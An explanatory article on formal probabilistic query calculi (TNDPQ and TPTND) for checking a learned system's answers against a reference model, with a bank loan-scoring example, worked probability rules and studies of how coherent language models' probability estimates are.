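# Formal query languages for checking the probabilities of a learned system against a reference model

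## What is asked of a learned system, and what its answers are compared with

A learned system is a program whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. For example, a bank can train a system on its past loans to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. Formal query languages are notations for asking such systems exact questions about probabilities, with rules for combining the answers. People use them to check a learned system against something whose behaviour they already know.

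If the bank retrains its scoring system on the records of a new branch in another region, the new version may not answer as the old one did. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, begin with a fictional case of this kind. Their bank has a model, M1, that performs well but discriminates against some ethnic and marital-status subgroups. The bank trains a second model, M2, on the same historical data with different settings, and retrains M1 on a local branch's data to get M3. Ceragioli and Primiero call M2 and M3 copies of M1, using "copy" for a model that differs from its original in the learning algorithm or the training data.

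The question "Does it answer as before?" is too vague to check. The bank has to specify which applicants and which answer it means, and how close the new answer must be to the old one.

### The parts of a query

A query, in this literature, usually has one form: with what probability does this variable take this value, given these facts? The facts make up the *condition list*, written σ, and the variable in question is the *target variable*. In one of Ceragioli and Primiero's examples the condition list describes an applicant who is 27, female, married or divorced, and not white. The target variable is the loan, the value is "yes", and the system's answer is 0.60. Their notation for the whole is

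σ ▷ Loan : yes₀.₆₀

where σ stands for the four facts. Such a line is a *judgement*, a formal statement that a system gives a certain probability to a certain answer under a condition list. (The sentence that explains the example has 0.65, apparently a slip, since all the later calculations use 0.60.)

The condition list does not have to specify the applicant's attributes exactly. An entry can leave two possibilities open, such as "married or divorced", or rule out only one, such as "not white". But each entry must be stated as certain, so the list cannot include "married with probability 0.8". Adding facts to the list narrows the group it describes.

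To check the retrained system, the bank runs the same query on M1 and M3 and compares the results. It counts them as a match if they differ by no more than the tolerance, ε. If M1 returns 0.60 and M3 returns 0.57, the results match at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.02.

### What can serve as a reference

The *reference model* is whatever people compare the learned system's answers with. Here it was M1, an original system, but a reference model does not have to be a system.

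Sometimes the reference probabilities come from mathematics and require no observation. *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system* (D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero, 2022) uses a fair die, which shows each face with probability 1/6. This is a known distribution, meaning a full list of the possible outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1.

There is no such list for loans, but there may be a statistic. Ceragioli and Primiero mention the objective probability that a candidate repays, which an analyst would estimate from records. This is arguably what the bank most wants to know, but it is hard to estimate because the bank never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

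An original system is much easier to consult, since the bank can query M1 as often as it likes. But M1's answers may have been wrong, and comparing M3 with M1 cannot reveal that.

### Reported probabilities and counted frequencies

Some systems report a probability with each case, as a credit scorer does. Others only produce outputs, so the checker has to run the system many times and count how often each output appears, because a single run shows very little. *A Typed λ-Calculus for Establishing Trust in Probabilistic Programs* (Genco and Primiero, 2023) points out that a typical probabilistic program has no single correct result, though people often have firm expectations about how frequently certain outputs should appear.

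D'Asaro and colleagues use different notation for these quantities to distinguish them. If an assumed distribution predicts 35 heads in 100 tosses, 0.35 is an expected probability. If 100 actual tosses then give 30 heads, 30/100 is a frequency, and the notation records the number of trials because 3 heads in 10 tosses is the same fraction but much weaker evidence. Their calculus has a trust rule for judging whether the gap between 0.35 and 30/100 is more than chance would produce.

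The kind of answer a checker can use depends partly on access to the system. LUCI Lab's *Logics for trustworthy digital copies* gives the example of a program that simulates a fair die. Someone who knows the program's probabilities can compare them with 1/6 without looking at its outputs. If the program is opaque, the checker can only count how often each output occurs. LUCI Lab, the Milan group to which Ceragioli and Primiero belong, classes machine-learning systems as opaque. That seems too strict for a system that returns a score with every decision, since the score is an output that anyone can read without seeing the code.

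A system's scores can differ from the rate of decisions based on them. Suppose a scorer reports a repayment probability of 0.60 for each member of a group, and the bank grants every loan that scores above 0.50. The group's approval rate will be 100%. Both figures are correct because one is the predicted chance of repayment and the other is the share of loans approved.

### Conditional probability and independence

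Take 100 applicants who share a condition list, and suppose that 50 of them are women and that 30 of these women get the loan. The probability that an applicant is a woman *and* gets the loan is 30/100, or 0.30. The probability that an applicant gets the loan *given that* she is a woman is 30/50, or 0.60, because the condition removes the 50 men before the counting starts. A probability worked out inside the group that meets a condition is a *conditional probability*, written Pr(loan | woman). The general definition is

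Pr(B | A) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(A)

and multiplying both sides by Pr(A) gives

Pr(A and B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A)

which for the loans is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, the figures that Ceragioli and Primiero use. Every query with a condition list asks for a conditional probability. Order matters in it. If 45 of the 100 applicants get a loan altogether, then Pr(woman | loan) is 30/45, about 0.67, and not 0.60.

Two events are *independent* when learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other, so Pr(B | A) = Pr(B). The probability of both is then the product of their separate probabilities. D'Asaro and colleagues pair a loaded die, which shows a 1 with probability 2/3, with a fair die, which shows a 2 with probability 1/6. The pair (1, 2) therefore has probability 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9, and it comes up twice in their illustrative run of 18 double throws.

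Gender and loan are not independent in the group of 100, since 0.45 of all applicants get the loan but 0.60 of the women do. Multiplying 0.45 by 0.50, the proportion of women, would give 22.5 women with a loan, but there are 30.

Two events can be dependent even though neither affects the other. In another example from D'Asaro and colleagues, a program A outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and controls two further programs, B and C. When A outputs 0, both must output 0; when A outputs 1, each outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. B therefore outputs 1 a quarter of the time, and so does C. If they were independent, they would both output 1 a sixteenth of the time, but they do so an eighth of the time because both depend on A. Among the runs in which A outputs 1, B and C *are* independent. Income and address in a loan file may well be dependent through some common cause in the same way,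 so a checker who wants to multiply probabilities needs a better reason to think the events independent than the absence of a direct link.

### Why a formal language

The question "How likely is it that a woman gets the loan?" could mean the chance of a loan among women, which is 0.60 in the group above, or the chance that an applicant is a woman with a loan, which is 0.30. An analyst who queried M1 for one and M3 for the other would find a difference of 0.30, even though the two systems agree perfectly. A formal language has a separate expression for each reading, so the record of a check shows which one the analyst meant.

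It also shows which answers follow from others. For this, the two Milan calculi use *natural deduction*, a style of proof that goes back to the logicians Gerhard Gentzen (1934) and Dag Prawitz (1965). *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) also draws on their work, for a system that returns probabilities instead of yes or no. In natural deduction, each logical word has its own rules. An *introduction rule* builds a complex statement from simpler ones, such as "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold". An *elimination rule* goes the other way and recovers "it is raining" from the combined statement. A proof is a chain of such steps, and a reader can check each step without understanding the rest.

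In the probabilistic version, every statement has a probability, and each rule specifies how to calculate the new probability from the old ones. An introduction step multiplies Pr(woman) = 0.50 by Pr(loan | woman) = 0.60 to get 0.30 for "woman and loan". An elimination step divides 0.30 by 0.50 to recover 0.60. The ordinary elimination rule needs only the combined statement, but the probabilistic rule also needs one of the two original probabilities, because many pairs of numbers multiply to 0.30.

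So a checker who has the answers to a few simple queries can calculate the answers to many complex ones without querying the system again. The same arithmetic can show that the system's answers are inconsistent. If a system gave 0.50 and 0.60 for the simple queries and 0.40 for the combined one, no single probability distribution could produce all three answers.

Ceragioli and Primiero's examples treat gender as a target variable, like the loan, but a scorer that the bank built to predict repayment does not normally estimate the chance that an applicant is a woman. With a real scorer, the 0.50 might have to come from another source, such as the bank's records, and the result would then no longer come from the system alone.

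### How this differs from verifying a program

Computer scientists have long proved things about programs, so one might hope to apply their methods to learned systems directly. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, explains why this does not quite work. The traditional task is to show

M ⊨ P

which reads "M satisfies P". M is a program, or an abstract model of one, and P is a property such as never reaching a deadlock, a state in which parts of the program wait for each other for ever. Often the verifier adds a description E of the surroundings, for instance of the operating system beneath a device driver, and proves E, M ⊨ P. For a learned model Wing proposes

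D, M ⊨ P

where D describes the data.

One reason for the change is that M and P are now probabilistic. A learned model assigns probabilities to its outputs, and the properties people want from it often concern real numbers and averages, whereas the older ones concerned discrete logic. Another reason is that a machine produced M, and a person may not be able to read it.

Wing thinks the role of data may be the bigger difference. A traditional proof covers *all* inputs or *all* runs. The nearest equivalent for a learned model would be a proof for all distributions of data, but Wing does not want one because models are built for the distributions that real-world phenomena produce, not for arbitrary ones. Someone therefore has to specify the distributions for which P should hold, and these must cover unseen data. Wing warns that this could be circular, since the assumptions about unseen data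 may be the same ones used to build the model. She suggests checking D separately with statistical tools, or starting with a D simple enough to inspect by hand and then refining it. In a later lecture, also titled *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2025) kept the formula and the open questions about D.

In the bank's case, M is the retrained M3, P is "its answers differ from M1's by at most ε", and D is the population of applicants at the new branch. M3 could match M1 on every kind of applicant the head office usually sees and still differ from it on applicants at the new branch.

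### What "trustworthy" means here

Wing's "trustworthy" covers a long list of properties, including reliability, safety, privacy and fairness, and she accepts that some desirable ones may be hard to formalise. In the Milan calculi, the word means only that a system's answers are close enough to the reference by a stated criterion, even if the reference is bad. M1, for example, discriminates, so if M3 reproduces its answers exactly, M3 counts as trustworthy with respect to M1 and also discriminates. Ceragioli and Primiero say that they study only the preservation of outputs, and they warn that ethical properties of the original may need special precautions.

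The choice of reference alone can determine whether a system passes. D'Asaro and colleagues imagine closed-source software that shortlists CVs, and they compare the share of women on its shortlist with the share in the Italian population. A shortlist with three women in ten passes that test, but the same shortlist fails when compared with a population that is 70% female. The employer cannot calculate which population a fair shortlist should mirror.

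### The two Milan calculi

Both calculi come from the Logic, Uncertainty, Computation and Information Lab (LUCI) at the University of Milan, and Giuseppe Primiero worked on both. The older one, Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction (TPTND), is used to compare observed frequencies with reference probabilities. It is "typed" because its notation treats the possible outputs of a process as types. TPTND grew out of SecureND, a family of logics with an explicit trust operator but no probabilities. A first version appeared in D'Asaro and Primiero (2021), *Probabilistic typed natural deduction for trustworthy computations*. A much larger version, written with Genco, followed in 2022, and the *Journal of Logic and Computation* published it as D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2025). Ceragioli and Primiero found TPTND too limited for asking how changing the training set or the learning algorithm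 affects trustworthiness, so they developed Typed Natural Deduction for Probabilistic Queries (TNDPQ), which is used to combine queries and to compare a copy with its original. Its journal version, Ceragioli and Primiero (2026), appeared in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* in February 2026.

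## How complex probabilistic queries are built from simple ones

Ceragioli and Primiero give TNDPQ introduction and elimination rules for "if", "and", "or" and "not", plus a rule called AtQuery that brings in the system's answers.

### The two sides of a judgement

Every judgement has the form

σ ▷ t : βₚ

where t is the target variable, β the value asked about and p the system's answer.

The left side is more restricted than the right. Each entry gives a value to one atomic variable, such as marital status. The value can be a basic one ("married") or a combination of basic values made with "or" (+) and "not" (⊥). The comma between entries means "and", so the left side has no other symbol for it. An "or" can only join values of the same variable, so "married or divorced" is allowed but "female or divorced" is not.

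The target on the right can be complex. ⟨Gender, Loan⟩ is a pair of variables considered jointly, and its value f × yes means "female and gets the loan". [Gender]Loan is a conditional, and its value f → yes means "gets the loan if female". The signs + and ⊥ work on this side too.

Ceragioli and Primiero's fuller notation, Γ ⊢ A_σ(t) : βₚ, also includes the training set Γ and the learning algorithm A. All the premises of a rule must share the same Γ and A, so a proof cannot combine an answer from the bank's old model M1 with one from the retrained M3.

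### Where the first numbers come from

The rule AtQuery has no premises. The analyst queries the system for the probability that an atomic variable takes a basic value, and records the answer as a judgement. Ceragioli and Primiero treat these judgements as axioms that import what the system has learned. No rule checks them, and every other probability in a proof is derived from them.

AtQuery allows "married or divorced" in the condition list, but many real scorers would not accept it. A scorer with one input column for marital status takes only one value there. The analyst then has to query "married" and "divorced" separately and combine the answers with the rules.

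No rule lets the analyst add a fact to the condition list and keep the old probability, since a narrower group can have a different loan rate. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) extends TNDPQ with labels for causal relations and a criterion for when this step is legitimate.

### "If" and "and"

Let σ now describe a person who is 27, married or divorced, and not white, with gender left open. If the system's answer for women in this group is

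σ, Gender : f ▷ Loan : yes₀.₆₀

then the introduction rule for "if" moves the gender to the right:

σ ▷ [Gender]Loan : (f → yes)₀.₆₀

The probability stays the same because the first line was already a conditional probability. The elimination rule moves the gender back. Ceragioli and Primiero still count these as two different queries. The first is about women, and the second is about what holds of the members of a mixed-sex group if they are women.

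The probability of a TNDPQ conditional depends only on the cases where the "if" part is true. Suppose a group has 50 women and 50 men, and 30 of the women get the loan. The conditional "if the person is a woman, the person gets the loan" has probability 30/50, or 0.60. In textbook logic, the same sentence is also true of every man, so it is true of 80 of the 100 people and has probability 0.80.

The rule for "and" multiplies a plain probability by a conditional one, as in 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 for "woman and approved". It has two versions, because the analyst can start from either variable:

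Pr(A) × Pr(B | A) = Pr(A and B) = Pr(B) × Pr(A | B)

The probabilities of two statements don't determine the probability that both are true. If half of 100 applicants are women and 45 applicants get a loan, the number of women with a loan could be anything from 0 to 45. *Incidence Calculus* (2013) attaches a set of cases to each statement instead of a number, so an analyst with a list of the women and a list of the borrowers can count the names on both. TNDPQ keeps only numbers, so it also needs the conditional probability to calculate the joint probability.

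### Running a rule backwards

Ceragioli and Primiero obtain the elimination rules from the introduction rules by a general recipe, the *inversion principle*. If an introduction rule calculates its conclusion from n premises, there are n corresponding elimination rules. Each takes the conclusion and all but one of the premises, and recovers the missing premise.

"And" has two introduction rules with two premises each, so it has four elimination rules, one for each premise. All four use division, as in the step from 0.30 back to 0.60.

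The divisor must not be zero. If the group contained no women, "woman" and "woman and approved" would both have probability 0, whatever the system's approval rate for women would be. The rate cannot be recovered from those two probabilities, so Ceragioli and Primiero do not allow the division in this case.

### "Or" and "not" in the target

The rule for "or" in the target adds the probabilities of the two outcomes. If a woman of 27 who is not white has probability 0.45 of being married and 0.10 of being divorced, she has probability 0.55 of being married or divorced. The elimination rules subtract one outcome's probability from that sum, so 0.55 − 0.10 gives 0.45 for "married". The rule for "not" subtracts an outcome's probability from one, which gives 0.90 for "not divorced".

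Addition is only correct if the two values are *mutually exclusive*, meaning that no subject can have both, so the rule includes this as an extra premise. The premise always holds for basic values, since each variable takes exactly one of them. For complex values, Ceragioli and Primiero check whether classical logic can derive a contradiction from the two values together, and they give a procedure that always produces an answer.

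For a single variable, the procedure rewrites each value as a list of basic values. If the basic values of marital status are single, married, divorced and widowed, "not (married or divorced)" becomes "single or widowed". Two values are exclusive if their lists have no member in common, so "not (married or divorced)" and "married" are exclusive.

Two pairs are exclusive if their first parts are exclusive or their second parts are. "Not (married and approved)" and "(married or divorced) and approved" are not exclusive, because a divorced applicant approved for a loan satisfies both.

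One clause of the procedure for pairs looks wrong as printed. It treats "neither A nor B" as incompatible with C whenever A or B is incompatible with C. It would therefore make "neither an approved woman nor a refused woman" incompatible with "an approved man", though an approved man fits both descriptions. A program can still decide whether two descriptions are compatible, because each variable has finitely many basic values. It can list every combination of values and look for one that satisfies both descriptions.

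The analyst also has to choose basic values that don't overlap. Ceragioli and Primiero give an example that divides ages into "up to 20", "20 to 30" and "30 or over", and they call these groups exclusive, but someone who is exactly 20 belongs to the first two. Adding the probabilities would count 20-year-olds twice.

### "Or" and "not" in the condition list

These rules are harder because they change the group that the query is about. For two exclusive conditions A and B, the formula is

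Pr(C | A or B) = [Pr(C | A) × Pr(A) + Pr(C | B) × Pr(B)] / [Pr(A) + Pr(B)]

with all the probabilities taken inside the group that σ describes. It is an average of the two rates, weighted by the size of each subgroup. The introduction rule needs four numbers, and so there are four elimination rules.

Ceragioli and Primiero calculate the loan approval rate for married women from two other rates, 0.60 for women who are married or divorced and 0.40 for divorced women. Out of 100 women, 45 are married and 10 are divorced. Of these 55 women, 33 get the loan (0.60 × 55), including 4 of the 10 divorced women. The other 29 loans go to the 45 married women, a rate of about 0.64. The combined rate of 0.60 does not show the wide gap between married women (0.64) and divorced women (0.40).

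For "not" the formula is

Pr(B | not A) = [Pr(B) − Pr(B | A) × Pr(A)] / [1 − Pr(A)]

It follows from the *law of total probability*, by which the overall rate is the average of the rate among the As and the rate among the rest, weighted by their shares. In the example, we can calculate the rate for white women from the rate for women who are not white. Out of 100 women aged 27 who are married or divorced, 75 get the loan and 80 are white. The 20 who are not white get 12 loans, at the known rate of 0.60. The 80 white women therefore get the other 63, a rate of about 0.79.

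The remaining elimination rules recover the shares, and they can magnify small errors. To get the share of married women back from the three loan rates and the share of divorced women, the analyst calculates

0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40) / (0.644 − 0.60) ≈ 0.45

If she uses the rounded rate of 0.64 instead of 0.644, she gets 0.50. The rounding changes the result by five percentage points because the formula divides by the small difference between two rates.

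### Whether one distribution lies behind the answers

Every formula so far is a theorem about a *joint distribution*, a single table that gives a probability to each full combination of values ("woman, approved", "woman, refused" and so on), with the probabilities adding up to 1. AtQuery does not guarantee that the system's answers all come from one such table. If they do, they are *coherent*, and any two proofs of the same judgement give the same number.

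Suppose a system returns 0.50 for "woman" and 0.60 for "approved, if a woman". In the reverse order, it returns 0.40 for "approved" and 0.60 for "a woman, if approved". For "woman and approved", the calculus then allows a correct proof of 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 by the first "and" rule and another of 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 by the second.

The elimination rules then pass the inconsistency on to other probabilities. Dividing the 0.30 for "woman and approved" by the 0.40 for "approved" gives 0.75 for "a woman, if approved", where the system itself gave 0.60. If the system had given 0.25 for "approved", the result would have been 1.2, which is not a valid probability. Ceragioli and Primiero remark in a footnote that an "and" has probability 0 whenever one of its parts does, and that the proofs ensure this without a special check. This also depends on coherent answers, because a system could give 0 for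 "woman" and still arrive at 0.24 for "woman and approved" by the second route.

The two routes differ by 0.06, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 when checking a copy. An analyst who used one route for M1 and the other for M3 could report a mismatch even though the two systems answer every simple query identically.

One remedy is to always query the values in the same order. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes the *chain rule*, which applies the "and" rule repeatedly. It multiplies the probability of the first value by that of the second given the first, then by that of the third given both, and so on. If the probabilities come from a real joint distribution, every order gives the same result. Even if they don't, multiplying the conditional probabilities in one fixed order produces a proper joint distribution. An analyst who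 always asks for gender first and then for the loan will therefore never meet the contradiction. But she has constructed that distribution herself, and it gives 0.75 where the system would return 0.60 if queried.

How serious this is depends on the system. An ordinary credit scorer does not estimate gender, so the second route does not exist. If its probabilities for "yes" and "no" always add up to 1, the right-hand rules for "or" and "not" hold by construction. A language model will answer a question in either direction and in many wordings, so its coherence has to be measured.

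### How coherent real models are

Text provides the most direct test of the "and" rules. A language model predicts text in small pieces called tokens, and the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that predicting the tokens in any order should give the same product, but that a model trained to predict forwards does not explicitly learn the probabilities needed to predict backwards. Testing the equality in such models requires training sibling models on different token orders.

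Some newer models fill in hidden tokens in any order, so one model is enough. Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, fixed a stretch of 128 tokens in each of 1,000 web texts and had LLaDA-2.1-mini score the same tokens in several orders. The average log-probability per token was −3.00 (a probability of about 5%) from left to right and −3.49 (about 3%) in the lowest-scoring order. So the model's conditional probabilities do not come from one joint distribution. The lowest-scoring order was artificial, though, because the next token was always the one to which the model gave the lowest probability. Orders that people would use in practice presumably differ by less.

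Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested "not" and "or". They compared Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, with the open language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of their 160 items had exactly one correct label out of three. For instance, a statement could follow from a text, contradict it, or do neither. They asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. For Qwen, the figures in the table use the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token of its answer.

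| Check | If coherent | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X" plus "not X": average distance from 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Three separate labels: average sum | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "X or Y" against "X" plus "Y": average difference | 0 | 0.138 | 0.158 |

Jev was much better at "not" but hardly better at "or". Random variation between calls would have produced a distance of only about 0.013 in the first row, so it doesn't fully explain Jev's errors. The errors were largest where the model was unsure, at 0.142 when its answer for X was between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.018 when it was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Qwen answered "no" to both "X" and "not X" in 196 of 480 cases.

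The form of the question also affected the results. When Li and colleagues had Qwen write out its probabilities, its average distance on "not" fell from 0.293 to 0.122. Jev can also take all three labels in one multiple-choice question. Its answers then always add up to 1, but they differed from its yes/no answers for the same labels by 0.09 on average. AtQuery assumes that a system has a single answer to each query, which is true of Jev and Qwen only once the analyst fixes the form of the question. Multiple choice is the safer form for "or" because it guarantees correct sums.

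Some of the incoherence may come from a general sensitivity to wording. Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases, but they cite an audit of Jev in which rewording a question changed Jev's answers about as much as negating the question did.

The left-hand rules rest on the law of total probability, which Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested on seven current language models. In one of his items, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close, and the model has to judge from their track records how careful each one is. He asked for the probability of closure directly. In separate calls, he asked how likely it was that a certain paper was careful, and how likely closure was if the paper was careful and if it was careless. The correct answers fit together:

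0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307

Two models came close to this standard. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from those calculated from its answers to the parts by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The medians were only 0.3 and 0.5 points, so a minority of items accounted for most of the difference. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent, with an average gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. All seven models did well when the prompt stated every number and the item was a short calculation. The gaps were largest for claims made up of several linked parts and for evidence described only in words.

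Potash worded some items in three ways to separate random variation from stable contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. The stable contradictions also varied from item to item, so a fixed correction would not work. These estimates come from 83 cases and have wide margins of error.

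Breaking a hard question into easier parts did not generally improve accuracy. For each of the seven models, the derived answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in fewer than half of the cases (39% to 49%). The gap between the two answers was more useful, because it helped show where the direct answer was wrong. Where the two were far apart, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as where they nearly agreed. Deriving an answer by a second route is therefore an easy way to find the answers that need checking, even when nobody knows the correct one.

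Weaker tests give a more flattering picture. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes a check that models never rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone. In English, three of five models never broke this rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. But the incoherent system with 0.30 and 0.24 for "woman and approved" would pass, since both numbers are below 0.40 and 0.50. Much older evidence comes from GPT-4. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its answers systematically broke the equation

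Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A and B) − Pr(A or B) = 0

which is the general form of the "or" rule, without the requirement that A and B exclude each other.

A checker who uses TNDPQ on a language model should test coherence on the queries involved before trusting a long proof. For the two best models in Potash's test, one application of a left-hand rule would usually stay within a tolerance of 0.05. For Jev's yes/no answers, a single "or" would on average be off by almost three times that tolerance.

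### Calculi with intervals and thresholds

TNDPQ gives every conclusion one exact probability, which is unusual among related systems. Ceragioli and Primiero compare it with the work of Boričić, whose 2019 calculus gives an interval from a to b for the probability of the whole inference from Γ to Δ. Her 2017 version gives only a lower bound. In TNDPQ, the probability applies to the value of the target variable, and the inference itself is certain. Ghilezan and colleagues (2018) use formulas to state that a program term has a given type with probability at least a threshold s, and they can combine these with ordinary true-or-false formulas.

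Some logics use intervals because exact premises seldom lead to exact conclusions. *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic* (2013) takes this point from Nilsson, who showed that exact probabilities for a set of statements generally fix only a range for the probability of a further statement. The most precise answer a logic can then give is the narrowest interval that the premises guarantee. TNDPQ avoids ranges by requiring enough premises in each rule to fix a single number. If a premise is missing, the proof stops, whereas an interval calculus would still give a partial answer.

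A drawback of intervals is that they can widen at each step. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* calculates how the bounds change under a standard set of rules for reasoning about what normally holds. Suppose the probability that an applicant gets a loan of over €10,000 lies between 0.55 and 0.60. The probability that she gets a loan of any size is then at least 0.55 but could be as high as 1, so after one step the upper limit carries no information.

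The two approaches also differ in how they handle inconsistent probabilities. Suppose a system gives 0.50 for "woman", 0.30 for "woman and approved" and 0.30 for "woman and refused". No distribution fits these answers, because the last two add up to 0.60 rather than 0.50. In the logic of *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, the narrowest interval for any further statement is then empty, which shows the analyst that something is wrong. In TNDPQ, the analyst would have to derive the same judgement twice to notice. If she allows each answer a margin of 0.05, the three become compatible, and an interval calculus can still use them.

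## Testing observed frequencies against a reference probability

TNDPQ starts from the probabilities a system reports. For systems that only output decisions, TPTND has rules for combining observed frequencies and for judging whether chance could explain their difference from a reference probability.

### Three kinds of statement

TPTND separates three things that people often call "the probability". For a coin they look like this:

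| Statement | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x : Heads₀.₅ | theoretical probability | An idealised coin x shows heads with probability 0.5 |
| t₁₀₀ : Heads˜₀.₅ | expected probability | In 100 tosses of the coin t, we expect half to be heads |
| t₁₀₀ : Heads₃₀/₁₀₀ | frequency | In 100 actual tosses of t, 30 were heads |

A rule called *expectation* always derives the second number from the first by copying the theoretical probability to a planned series of n trials. Only the third statement requires data.

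Each statement can be written to the right of the sign ⊢, with a list of assumed probabilities, called the *context*, on the left. The context for a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. D'Asaro and colleagues represent an opaque system, whose probabilities are unknown, by giving every output the whole range from 0 to 1. The ordinary rules derive no probabilities from such a context, but the trust rules can be applied to it.

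In the bank's case, the theoretical probability could be a reference approval rate of 0.60 for some group of applicants. The context for the retrained model M3 is unknown, and the frequency is the share of applicants M3 approves in a sample from that group.

### How trials become a frequency

The *event* rule describes a single run of a process. It adds one outcome to a list, and each outcome has a fixed probability. The *sampling* rule then replaces the outcomes of n runs with one frequency, and the *update* rule merges a frequency f from n runs with a frequency g from m further runs:

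f × n/(n + m) + g × m/(n + m)

Merging the frequencies gives the same result as counting all the runs together. If a die shows a 1 in two of four throws and then in one of four more, the merged frequency is 3/8.

The event rule assumes that the probability stays the same from run to run and that the runs are independent. Dice rolls meet both assumptions, but runs of a learned system may not. A credit scorer normally gives the same applicant the same decision, so 100 runs on one applicant would produce a frequency of 0 or 1. The trials therefore have to be different applicants, drawn at random from the group that the condition list describes. If the bank takes the first 100 applications in January, or if many of them come from couples who apply together, the rule's assumptions do not hold for its data.

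### Logical operations on samples

TPTND handles "or" by adding the frequencies of two outputs of the same process, and the elimination rule subtracts one of them to recover the other. Both steps are exact because the outputs of a process are mutually exclusive.

TPTND's rule for "and" combines two processes, each run n times, by multiplying their frequencies. D'Asaro and colleagues assume that any two processes with different names are independent, an assumption TNDPQ does not need. If the analyst treated gender and loan as two processes, TPTND's rule would give 0.225 for "woman with a loan" in the earlier group of 100 applicants, where the true share is 0.30.

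The product estimates how often a pair of results would occur if the two processes were independent. Even when they are independent, it is not an observed frequency. In one example, a coin shows heads in two of three throws and another shows tails in one of three. The rule gives the pair a frequency of 2/9, but three throws of a pair can only produce 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A checker who still has the individual results should count the pairs instead, because a large gap between the counted frequency and the product is a sign of dependence.

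For "if", an introduction rule records that one process depends on another, and the elimination rule multiplies the probability of the condition by the probability of the result given that condition. Suppose one coin is fair, and a second coin shows tails 45% of the time when the first shows heads. Elimination gives 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, the share of throws with heads on the first coin and tails on the second, which excludes throws where both coins show tails.

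To get the overall rate, the analyst would have to add up both cases, and D'Asaro and colleagues acknowledge that their calculus cannot always do this. They describe a program C that always outputs 0 if a fair program A outputs 0, and outputs 0 half the time if A outputs 1. C therefore outputs 0 with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, but this number cannot be derived in TPTND. It can be derived in TNDPQ, using the rule for "or" in the condition list.

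TPTND is more permissive in another respect, because its *weakening* rule allows adding facts to the left side without changing the probability, provided the new facts are independent of the old ones.

### Bayesian updating

A sample can also change how much weight an analyst gives to competing hypotheses. In an example from D'Asaro and colleagues, someone draws one of five coins without looking. Two are fair, one shows heads with probability 0.8, and two show heads with probability 0.9. The drawn coin then lands heads in two of three tosses.

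The update rule for hypotheses multiplies each prior weight by the probability of the observed tosses under that hypothesis. If a is the probability of heads and k of the n tosses were heads, the second factor is aᵏ(1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This gives

- 0.40 × 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.0500 for a fair coin
- 0.20 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.0256 for the 0.8 coin
- 0.40 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.0324 for a 0.9 coin

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.108, makes the new weights add up to 1. The weight of "fair" rises from 0.40 to 0.46, and the weight of the 0.9 coins falls from 0.40 to 0.30.

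Unlike the trust rules, this rule requires a finite list of hypotheses and a prior weight for each. A bank may have no good basis for choosing them.

### The trust rules

There are two rules for trust and two for its negation, written UTrust. In the notation of D'Asaro and colleagues, with ⟹ between the premises and the conclusion, they are:

IT: Γ ⊢ x : α_a, Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f, |a − f| ≤ ε(n) ⟹ Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f)

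ET: Γ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f) ⟹ Γ, x_u : α_[a − ε(n), a + ε(n)] ⊢ u_n : α_f

IUT: Γ ⊢ x : α_a, Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f, |a − f| > ε(n) ⟹ Γ, Δ ⊢ UTrust(u_n : α_f)

EUT: Γ ⊢ UTrust(u_n : α_f) ⟹ Γ, x_u : α_[0, 1] − [a − ε(n), a + ε(n)] ⊢ u_n : α_f

Γ is the context of the reference, and Δ, which may be unknown, is the context of the system under test. The introduction rules compare the reference probability a with the observed frequency f. If they differ by at most ε(n), the checker may write Trust; otherwise, it may write UTrust.

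The elimination rules recover the observed frequency and add a range of possible probabilities for the system. Eliminating Trust gives every value within ε(n) of the reference probability, and eliminating UTrust gives all other values.

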